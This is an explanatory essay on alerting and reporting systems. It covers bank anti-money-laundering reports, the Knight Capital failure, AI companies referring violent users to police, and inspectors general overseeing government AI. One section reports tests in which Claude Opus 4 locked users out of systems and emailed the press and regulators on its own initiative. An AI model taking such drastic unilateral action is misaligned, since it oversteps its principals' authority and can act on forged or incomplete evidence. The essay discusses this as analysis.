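With a fine of \$10 million, not reporting a clean-looking transaction costs the bank \$112 on average. A report costs only \$50, so the bank reports everything. A reported transaction is then no more likely to be laundering than any other, so the authority has to spread its effort evenly. It catches about 9% of the laundering, the same share as if the bank had never filed a report. If fines are very low, the bank has no reason to examine transactions. Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine up to a point and then fall sharply.

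Takáts recommends lower fines, a fee for each report, and perhaps a period free of fines for banks that report well. He also concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The authority would investigate more when laundering is more harmful, which raises the chance of a fine, so a smaller fine would have the same effect on the bank.

The collapse is so complete because reports in the model contain no details. Real reports describe what the bank saw, so investigators who have time to read them can tell weak ones from strong ones. A fee would also discourage some honest reports, particularly from small banks.

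### Evidence for and against crying wolf

Takáts compared his model with US data up to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from \$0.1 million in 2002 to \$35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

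This is consistent with the model but does not prove it. The data cover only a few years, and the September 2001 attacks fall in the middle of them. Federal investigators who moved to terrorism cases would have brought fewer laundering prosecutions regardless of what the banks did.

Italian data suggest the opposite. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible if Italian banks were initially under too little pressure, because Takáts expects more pressure to help until it becomes excessive. Nobody has established how much pressure is excessive for US banks.

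The United States doesn't collect figures on how many suspicious activity reports help to solve a crime, which would be the best test of their usefulness. Financial institutions filed more than 2.3 million of these reports in 2019, about half of them from banks. Takáts cites a FinCEN estimate that each takes between half an hour and three hours to complete, which would come to between 1.2 and 6.9 million hours. A 2021 law required the Department of Justice to report every year how often suspicious activity reports contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO found that none of the agencies the department asked had supplied the statistics, and that FinCEN therefore couldn't give banks comprehensive feedback on which reports were useful.

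GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. This figure doesn't cover suspicious activity reports. The rate for those could be much higher, because banks must file cash reports for every large cash transaction, suspicious or not.

Law enforcement agencies value the reports. In a GAO survey published in 2020, more than 72% of personnel at six federal agencies said they had used reports required by the Bank Secrecy Act, which include both kinds, in investigations between 2015 and 2018. A report on the café owner may look worthless until a drugs investigation turns up his name two years later and the report leads detectives to his other accounts. The survey measured whether personnel used the reports, not what they achieved with them, and agencies have little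 reason to criticise information that costs them almost nothing. But it describes a use that the crying-wolf model leaves out, which is searching the database for a name. Unnecessary reports do little damage to that search, because nobody has to read the other two million, but they do much more damage to the work of an investigator who reads new reports to look for crimes.

Banks bear most of the cost. GAO found that complying with the Act took about 2% of operating expenses at the smaller institutions it examined and less than 1% at the larger ones. Banks and their trade associations question whether the benefits justify the expense, and neither they nor the police can settle the argument without figures on results.

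### Reducing the pressure on banks

The US government is moving in the direction that Takáts recommended. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would limit certain enforcement actions against banks with properly established anti-money-laundering programmes to the most serious deficiencies in how they run them. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) notes that FinCEN accepts that banks can't detect and report everything. The rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN finalises it. It was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

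Takáts's model supports both answers. A smaller risk of punishment should reduce defensive reports, but if the risk falls too far, banks will stop looking for suspicious transactions. The number of reports would drop in both cases, so FinCEN can't use it to tell which is happening. FinCEN would need to know whether the remaining reports were more useful to investigators, and the agencies don't track that.

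The Treasury may also raise the dollar thresholds. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that he was working on increases that would take account of how long a bank had known its customer. According to FinCEN figures that GAO published in 2020, doubling the thresholds would have cut banks' cash reports by 65% in 2018 but their suspicious activity reports by only 21%. A higher dollar threshold is also cruder than a stricter alert threshold, because it removes small transactions, however suspicious, rather than the least suspicious ones.

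### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

A bank has weeks to decide whether to report a suspicious transaction, but staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, didn't know they had 89 minutes to prevent a disaster. An order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, describes the case.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the servers that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. That server still had Power Peg, an old program Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since moved the function that notified Power Peg when an order was complete, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

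On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent automatic emails that mentioned the order software and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The SEC found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that 97 of these emails went to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30, and that nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

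When trading began, the old program kept sending orders without recording that the customer orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than \$460 million.

The missed server caused all 97 emails at Knight, so every one pointed to a real fault, but nobody had the job of reading them. A bank's analysts do read their alerts, though they may overlook a good one among a hundred bad ones.

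When the market opened, senior employees noticed a large volume of shares building up in an account for unmatched trades. Knight had set a limit of \$2 million for that account, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits, raised no automatic alerts and couldn't stop orders. Technicians tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and needed to give staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

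Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay \$12 million, according to an SEC (2013) press release. The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation, or a procedure for monitoring the emails, could have prevented the losses.

### What an alert needs

An alert needs a named recipient, because members of a group can each assume that someone else is dealing with it. US banks must designate someone to coordinate compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, so a regulator knows whom to ask about a neglected alert. Nobody has that role once a bank's report reaches FinCEN's database, where investigators have to search for it.

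The faster the harm, the shorter the recipient's deadline needs to be. Thirty days may be acceptable for a report that helps detectives later, but it is too long to stop a payment. At Knight, even an hour would have been too long once trading had begun. The deadline should also run from the time of the alert, since otherwise a backlog extends it.

Someone also needs the authority to stop the activity, and instructions on when to use it. Knight's technicians could change the software on live servers but had no rule for when to disconnect. Responders at OpenAI faced a similar choice on 27 June 2026, when they correctly identified what the agents were doing and let the test continue. A bank's report doesn't block the transaction, so the bank has to decide separately whether to refuse a payment or close an account.

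The case for stopping automatically when nobody responds in time depends on the precision of the alerts and the harm a mistaken stop would do. If the imaginary bank blocked every transaction its software flagged, it would stop 99,990 legitimate payments to catch 900 illicit ones. At Knight, an automatic halt when the account passed its \$2 million limit would have interrupted trading but could have saved most of the \$460 million. Stopping an AI agent in a test is closer to Knight's case, because an hour's pause usually does little harm.

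Finally, the organisation needs a record of the response, including a decision to do nothing. If an analyst closes the alert on the café owner and police later charge him with laundering, the bank can use the record to find out whether she misjudged the evidence or never saw it. The bank would retrain her if she misjudged it, and hire more analysts or tighten the threshold if she never saw it.

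## Alerts to trust-and-safety teams: when an AI company tells the police

An AI company that finds a user describing a shooting has mostly been free to decide whether to tell the police, whereas an American bank has to report a customer it suspects of money laundering. The decision usually starts with the AI company's trust-and-safety team, which enforces the rules on how people may use its service, and may then go to lawyers and executives.

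In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user in British Columbia. It banned her account but did not alert them. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400, and then herself.

### From a conversation to the police

Suppose a ChatGPT user writes over several evenings that a colleague humiliated him, that he has bought a gun and that he knows when the man leaves work. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the case could go through five steps:

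1. Software flags the conversation. OpenAI uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threats and harmless remarks), reasoning models and tools that recognise known material.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The user may turn out to be writing a crime novel. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or ask for a closer look.
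3. If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the user from opening another. He can appeal.
4. If there are signs of serious harm outside the chat, OpenAI investigates further and rates the risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases.
5. If the conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

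OpenAI's published procedure doesn't specify who makes the final decision. Brian Fishman, its head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry in November 2026 that experts on the legal team make the judgement calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that when users threaten only themselves, OpenAI directs them to helplines and, to protect their privacy, doesn't automatically refer them to the police.

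Police face more procedural friction when they request a conversation from OpenAI than OpenAI faces when it volunteers one. OpenAI's rules for government requests (OpenAI, 2026) require US police to get a warrant or its equivalent to obtain what a user wrote, unless someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI can refuse even these emergency requests. In the second half of 2025, it received ten and disclosed data in response to one. When OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative, no judge reviews the disclosure, and the company chooses what to send.

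Anthropic follows a similar sequence but has published less about it. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two referrals from that year. On a Friday in August, a man told Claude he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned him. He said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she said she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, a human team read them, and deputies arrested her. She told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

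Both reports seem defensible, since Anthropic could not have known whether the man was joking. But Brinsa found no published account of who at Anthropic decides to report a threat, how quickly, or by what threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether a delay of more than three days was normal for a threat against a named person.

### The decision of June 2025

OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

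In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers had considered both whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. She said they did not find "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

Under this threshold, a threat must be both credible, meaning the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent, meaning it is likely to happen soon. The imminence test may have mattered more, because the attack came eight months after the ban. Someone who had correctly predicted the attack in June could still have concluded that it was not imminent, so the threshold itself may have been at fault even if staff applied it properly.

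British Columbia's government disputes this in its lawsuit against OpenAI. It alleges that the reviewers judged her a credible risk and recommended a referral, but the company's leaders refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026). If that is true, the leaders overruled people who had read the conversations and reached the right conclusion. OpenAI has cited the user's privacy in its defence. Privacy was a reason for caution, but the company's privacy policy for users outside Europe and the United States, including the version in force that June, allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public.

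A record written in June 2025, naming whoever decided and giving their reasons, would do much to settle this dispute. OpenAI has published no such record, and outsiders know about the internal discussion mainly from journalists and the lawsuit. OpenAI gave the conversations to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which is investigating the attack, but only after the shooting. It has refused to show them to the province, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The public therefore can't compare what she wrote with the threshold OpenAI applied.

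Van Rootselaar also got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed. O'Leary wrote that the company found this account only after the suspect's name became public. A ban by itself can leave a company knowing less about a dangerous user than before, because the user may continue on a new account that the company hasn't linked to the old one.

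### How many others a lower threshold would have caught

OpenAI's decision not to report this user is easier to fault now that everyone knows what she did. In June 2025, its staff had to choose a rule for every account that looked like hers. Judging them fairly would require knowing how many such accounts there were and how many of their owners went on to hurt anybody, and OpenAI has published neither number.

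OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, another summary of the Journal's reporting. It has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if it found it today. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. At that rate, it would make about 800 a year, 27 to 53 times the old figure.

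On these numbers, a rule that would have caught her account adds several hundred referrals a year. The rule's own share is probably lower, because OpenAI's user numbers, detection software and fear of another disaster have presumably also pushed the figure up. Police forces around the world could look into 800 cases a year. But reporting every account banned for violent content would produce mostly false alarms, as with the banks' alerts, because real attackers are rare.

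OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company has not said how many referrals led to arrests, which countries received them or how many conversations they came from. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including any of this information.

People who don't know the outcome could judge the June decision more fairly than people who do. OpenAI could mix the Tumbler Ridge conversations with those of a few hundred other accounts it banned that year, remove identifying details, and ask reviewers who don't recognise the case which accounts they would refer to the police. The decision would look poor if they picked the Tumbler Ridge account along with 20 others, but much more reasonable if they picked 200 others before it.

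Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the attack. British Columbia claims that one telephone call could have. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* notes that the police had already dealt with the family over mental health and firearms. That history might have made officers take a report from OpenAI more seriously, but it also means they had some warning signs without one.

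### What the police receive

A referral from OpenAI led to a stalking prosecution in Florida. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and he was soon writing about raping and killing his former girlfriend. OpenAI informed the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by USA Today. When officers visited the woman, she described months of unwanted calls and messages. She had kept screenshots, so the police had evidence that didn't come from ChatGPT. The man pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

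The referral was useful but may have been slow. The man wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. If he wrote this in March, as 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, his deadline had passed before the sheriff's office had the file. The published accounts don't show whether OpenAI or the FBI was responsible for any delay.

The file also left out ChatGPT's replies, although it included the man's messages. According to Rijo, a lawyer in Brazil has complained of the same omission in another referral. In that case, OpenAI sent a tip to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's justice ministry, and police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer, who denies guilt, spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag.

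ChatGPT's replies matter because a user's sentence about killing someone reads differently if ChatGPT had just asked for the next chapter of a thriller. The replies could also show that ChatGPT encouraged the user, as British Columbia alleges in the Tumbler Ridge case, so OpenAI has an interest in what the file leaves out. A court can demand the full conversation later if it still exists, but OpenAI warns the police that it may not keep records unless they ask. If they do, it preserves the records for 90 days, which the police can extend by another 90. OpenAI could easily improve this by keeping both sides of every conversation it refers.

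### What changed after the shooting

OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. In her February letter, O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to consider a risk imminent. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its software flags a conversation.

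Some of this work had begun months before the letter, and so before the shooting. A weakness in how companies usually change such rules is that a new threshold applies only to accounts the software flags from then on, while older cases stay closed. If OpenAI had reviewed its recent bans when it loosened its criteria, it might have reported Van Rootselaar in time.

In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town that he was "deeply sorry", according to DW. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", Fortune (2026) reports. He had already called for a national threshold at which AI companies must report a user.

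On 21 September the province sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. It accuses them of negligence, of aiding and abetting a mass shooting and of selling a defective product. It wants them to pay for a new school, change ChatGPT and hand over the conversations. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, has also asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their technology. When Tom's Hardware reported on the suit, it counted 37 other lawsuits in the United States over the shooting, and OpenAI had not yet answered the province's complaint. In July the RCMP said its criminal investigation had made significant progress and that charges remained possible. A coroner's inquest is also due.

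If the province's lawsuit goes ahead, it could reveal more than OpenAI's letter or apology did, because a court can order the company to produce its internal messages from June 2025 and require the people who wrote them to answer questions.

### A million reports about child abuse

US law already requires technology companies to report any apparent child sexual exploitation they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that reviews reports and passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. That is roughly 300 times its rate of referrals over violence, although the comparison is loose because software has to interpret threats but can detect known images by matching them.

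AI companies' reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in 2025 show that a large number of alerts can be almost useless. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, compared with 67,000 in 2024. The vast majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected child sexual abuse material in data it gathered to train AI models. Amazon gave no details about where the data came from, so NCMEC could not use the reports to find a victim or an offender. The reports from other AI companies did contain information that the police could act on.

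Amazon said it had deliberately set its scanning to catch too much, which makes sense for cleaning training data because losing a harmless picture hardly matters and keeping an illegal one could do real damage. The same setting works poorly for alerts that an organisation has to read. NCMEC needed the web address of each picture far more than it needed another report, and a duty that specifies only when to report doesn't ensure that the report contains useful information.

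The totals also don't reliably show the amount of abuse. OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or image. *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* points out that a company can also file more reports because it changed its criteria or software, even when nothing has changed among its users.

Better detection can reduce the time reviewers waste on false alerts. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a classifier for child sexual abuse images. In early tests with partners, it flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). If reviewers previously had to look at 1,000 images to find 200 abusive ones, they would now look at 520, and the share of flagged images that were abusive would rise from 20% to 38%. No comparable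 figures exist for threats of violence, where people can disagree about whether an alert was correct even after reading the whole conversation.

### Should companies have a duty to report?

Supporters of a legal duty argue that a company shouldn't be free to ignore a danger that its staff have recognised. They often compare it with therapists' duty. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim.

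The comparison gives the supporters only limited help. The psychologist did tell the police, but nobody warned Tarasoff. An AI company often can't warn the victim, because it may not know who the victim is. California later limited the therapist's duty to victims the therapist can reasonably identify, and a similar limit might have excluded Tumbler Ridge if the user never named a target. A therapist also knows the patient, while OpenAI's reviewers see text from a few of its hundreds of millions of users.

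Opponents worry most about wrongful police visits. An officer who expects an armed killer may frighten or hurt someone who was joking or writing fiction. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that referring users too readily could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page critical of OpenAI from the law firm Edelson, cites this defence. The concern is serious, but it is more about how the police respond than whether they should know. Officers could start by checking their own records and telephoning the family.

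Users may also stop confiding in chatbots. Many were angry when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it reviewed threatening conversations and might report them (Al-Sibai, Futurism). The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* cites an Australian study that found children may be more comfortable disclosing sexual abuse to a chatbot than to a responsible adult. Someone who fears a report can also switch to a model that runs on their own computer, so that no company reads the conversation.

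Some evidence for this effect comes from therapists' patients. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and estimated that laws imposing a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. One study of state laws can't settle the matter, and its result may not apply to chatbots, which aren't a treatment. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting necessarily saves lives.

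A law that punished companies for failing to report, but never for making a bad report, would give them the same incentive banks have to report almost everything. A better law would first require companies to record each decision on a case that reaches the final stage of review, including decisions not to report, and let a regulator inspect a sample. This would have changed little for users in 2025, but the records would have shown who made the Tumbler Ridge decision and how many similar cases OpenAI had closed. A parliament could then base a reporting threshold on those figures.

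Some alerts could go to people other than the police, such as parents. OpenAI plans to notify parents if it pauses a teenager's account for repeated discussions of violence, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Parents can often judge a remark better than a stranger can, although a parent may also be the intended victim, as at Tumbler Ridge. But Common Sense Media, a non-profit, found in October 2026 that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers' accounts were used to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

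### Should the model itself contact outsiders?

In all of these cases, people decided whether to call the police, but an AI agent with access to email could contact the police on its own. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published in May 2025, describes tests that gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing, tools such as email, and instructions to take initiative or act boldly. The model often took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and emailing the press and law enforcement. In one example, it wrote to US regulators alleging that a drug company had falsified the results of a clinical trial.

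The company was fictional, and the instructions encouraged bold action, so the tests don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter this behaviour. Anthropic wrote that such reporting might be appropriate in principle but could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. It advised customers to be careful with instructions that encourage bold action.

Anthropic's later rules are firmer. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. It argues that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could be very harmful and that society has no arrangements for dealing with such reports. OpenAI took a similar position in 2025 in its Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, which forbids its models to act as enforcers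 of law or morality and gives whistleblowing as an example. A model can still speak to the user. In a Missouri case that The AZB describes, ChatGPT urged a student whose messages were growing aggressive to call the emergency services himself.

The best argument for letting a model report an offence is that the people who would otherwise decide whether to report it may be the ones committing it. A manager who is falsifying a trial, for example, won't forward the evidence. A model could also act within seconds, whereas Anthropic took from Friday to Tuesday to act on a threat to its own chief executive.

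But a model usually can't check the documents it receives, and anyone who wanted to harm a rival could feed it forged ones. If thousands of companies use the same model, one flaw in its judgement could cause thousands of false accusations. Whoever received a report from the model would also have nobody to question about the grounds for it.

An authorised internal channel would avoid much of this. The company that deploys an agent could let it send a warning, with the evidence attached, to a named person outside the agent's team, such as a compliance officer or a member of the board's audit committee. That person could check the documents and would have to answer for ignoring them. METR found that none of the agents it studied in the Hugging Face attack had tried to warn a human, so developers would also have to train models to use the channel and test whether they do.

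## Alerts to inspectors general: oversight of AI in the US government

An employee who found a US government agency misusing an AI system would naturally report it to the agency's inspector general. Most large federal agencies have one. Inspectors general audit and investigate their agencies from inside, and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Congress began creating these posts in the 1970s, after the Watergate scandal. They are the closest thing in the government to the named recipient that Knight Capital's emails lacked.

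### Powers of an inspector general

If an analyst at an intelligence agency notices that an AI system has been searching intercepted messages for journalists' names, she can report it to the inspector general of the intelligence community, whose remit covers 18 organisations and about 120,000 people. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes the office's legal powers. The office may question any employee or contractor and see any record it needs, however secret. It can also issue subpoenas, refer possible crimes to the attorney general and report its findings to Congress.

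An inspector general can't order an agency to switch off an AI system. Inspectors general make recommendations, the agency's head decides whether to follow them, and Congress may hear about a refusal. In Bovens's terms, an inspector general can ask questions and pass judgment but depends on others to impose consequences.

The office also has less access in practice than the law gives it. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it faced substantial delays in getting information. It has no direct technical access to most records outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. It often has to request records from staff who work closely with, or even for, the person under investigation, which creates opportunities for concealment, according to the report. The analyst's evidence might therefore reach investigators through the manager who ordered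 the searches. A tamper-evident log would help only if the inspector general already held earlier hashes from it.

### Twenty-one days to reach Congress

For the most serious complaints in the intelligence agencies, Congress created a faster route. An "urgent concern" is a serious or flagrant abuse, violation of law or other problem in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about one, or a reprisal against someone who reported one. Disagreements about policy don't count. The route has four steps:

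1. The employee gives the complaint to the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible and, if so, sends it to the director of national intelligence.
3. The director has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, the employee may approach the committees directly, but only after notifying the director and obtaining instructions on how to do so securely.

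A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within 21 days. In both versions of the route, the complaint goes through the director, even when it is about the director or the president.

In 2019 this stalled the best-known complaint of its kind, in which an intelligence officer reported on 12 August that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint an urgent concern that appeared credible, and two weeks later he sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire. Maguire should have forwarded it by 2 September, but he consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. The department's lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because it was about the president's diplomacy, not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. The committees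 received it on 25 September, 44 days after the officer filed it.

The lawyers had an arguable reading of the statute. But if the executive branch can overrule the inspector general on what counts as urgent, it can also decide whether the seven-day deadline applies. Atkinson got around this by telling the committees on 9 September that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents, so they knew what to demand.

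ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) attacks Atkinson's judgment and claims that he relied on second-hand information and biased witnesses. Even if that is right, the law lets the director attach comments, so the committees could have weighed the objection themselves.

Another complaint took more than eight months. In May 2025 someone accused the then director, Tulsi Gabbard, of distributing classified information along political lines, and her office's lawyers of failing to report a potential crime. According to PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*, the inspector general at the time found that the first claim didn't appear credible, and was unable to assess the second. The seven-day deadline covers only complaints found credible, so the complainant needed security instructions from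 Gabbard herself.

The "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in Congress and the senior members of the intelligence committees, received the complaint on 2 February 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*, Gabbard had given her final approval three days earlier, and the members had to read the complaint and return it without taking notes. Two senior Democrats objected in a letter, reproduced in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). They wrote that Gabbard had blamed part of the delay on a lawyer for not telling her that she owed the complainant instructions, and that she still hadn't provided those instructions. Her office also refused to show them the full intelligence report behind the complaint, citing executive privilege,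 which protects some presidential communications.

However, the current inspector general, Christopher Fox, described the intelligence report as the "most sensitive to date" in any urgent-concern complaint, according to KRDO. He also wrote that he would probably not classify the same allegations as an urgent concern today, Newsday (2026) reports. The complaint may have been weak, and its secrecy may have been an obstacle. But the committees could have dismissed a weak complaint in the summer of 2025, and the office accused in it controlled much of the delay.

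### The removals of January 2025

Presidents can also replace the recipient of an alert. In 2020 Trump dismissed Atkinson and another inspector general, saying he had lost confidence in them. Congress responded in 2022 (The Washington Times, 2025) with a law that requires the president to give it 30 days' notice of each dismissal and a substantive, case-specific explanation.

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notice, including all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to TribLive. Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, including Michael Missal of the Department of Veterans Affairs.

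In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had almost undoubtedly broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors general he had fired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. She reasoned that the president could give notice and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her finding that losing those 30 days "is not irreparable harm". She left open whether they could get other remedies, such as back pay, and paused the case until the Supreme Court decided another dispute over the president's power to remove officials. The case resumed in July 2026, when she told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

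The 2022 law is an example of procedural friction. It slows a dismissal and requires the president to give reasons, which gives Congress time to object. Once Trump had skipped the procedure, a court could no longer easily restore that opportunity.

The effect on oversight is harder to measure. Missal's former office published a critical report on AI in June 2026, so an inspector general's staff can still do useful work after losing their chief. But outsiders can't count the investigations that a more cautious successor never opens, or the employees who decide that reporting isn't worth the risk.

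### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. VA staff are allowed to enter patients' information into both. A doctor can paste in details of an appointment and ask for a draft of the medical note.

The inspectors found that the department had no way to identify records written with AI. If a doctor discovered that VA GPT had invented an allergy, nobody could search for other notes with the same fault. The inspectors also searched the system in which staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and staff might well file a case under what happened to the patient without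 mentioning the tool.

The VA also could not measure how often clinicians used the tools. The best evidence was indirect. One staff forum about VA GPT had almost 11,000 active users in 90 days, and 79 of the 135 prompts employees had shared in an app were clinical. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a fabrication rate of 1.5%. About 44% of the fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The VA's own rate could be higher or lower, but the department can't measure it without labelled records.

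The VA took more care with Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed that tool as "high-impact", a federal category that requires testing before use, ongoing monitoring and extra human oversight. The chat tools could draft similar notes, but VA leaders compared them to search engines and left responsibility with the user. The inspectors rightly rejected the comparison, because a chat tool, unlike a search engine, writes new text that may go into a patient's record.

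The inspectors sent a warning on 15 January 2026, three weeks before they finished analysing the evidence. In response, the VA gave its patient-safety centre a seat on an AI committee and planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. The centre had asked for that category in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had not reached a decision.

The department's formal reply was slower. In it, the department agreed to consider extending the Scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and to monitor AI risks through its safety programmes. It agreed only "in principle" to define which clinical uses it permits, but promised guidance on them, including penalties for misuse. It aims to do all three by April 2027, 15 months after the warning. The inspectors can follow up, but they can't suspend the tools in the meantime.

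### Missing assessments at the tax agency

A separate inspector general oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. In autumn 2026 that office reported on five high-impact AI systems that help the IRS select its work. According to ExecutiveGov's (2026) summary, two of the systems had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under older federal guidance. Four of the five had no records of data-quality testing.

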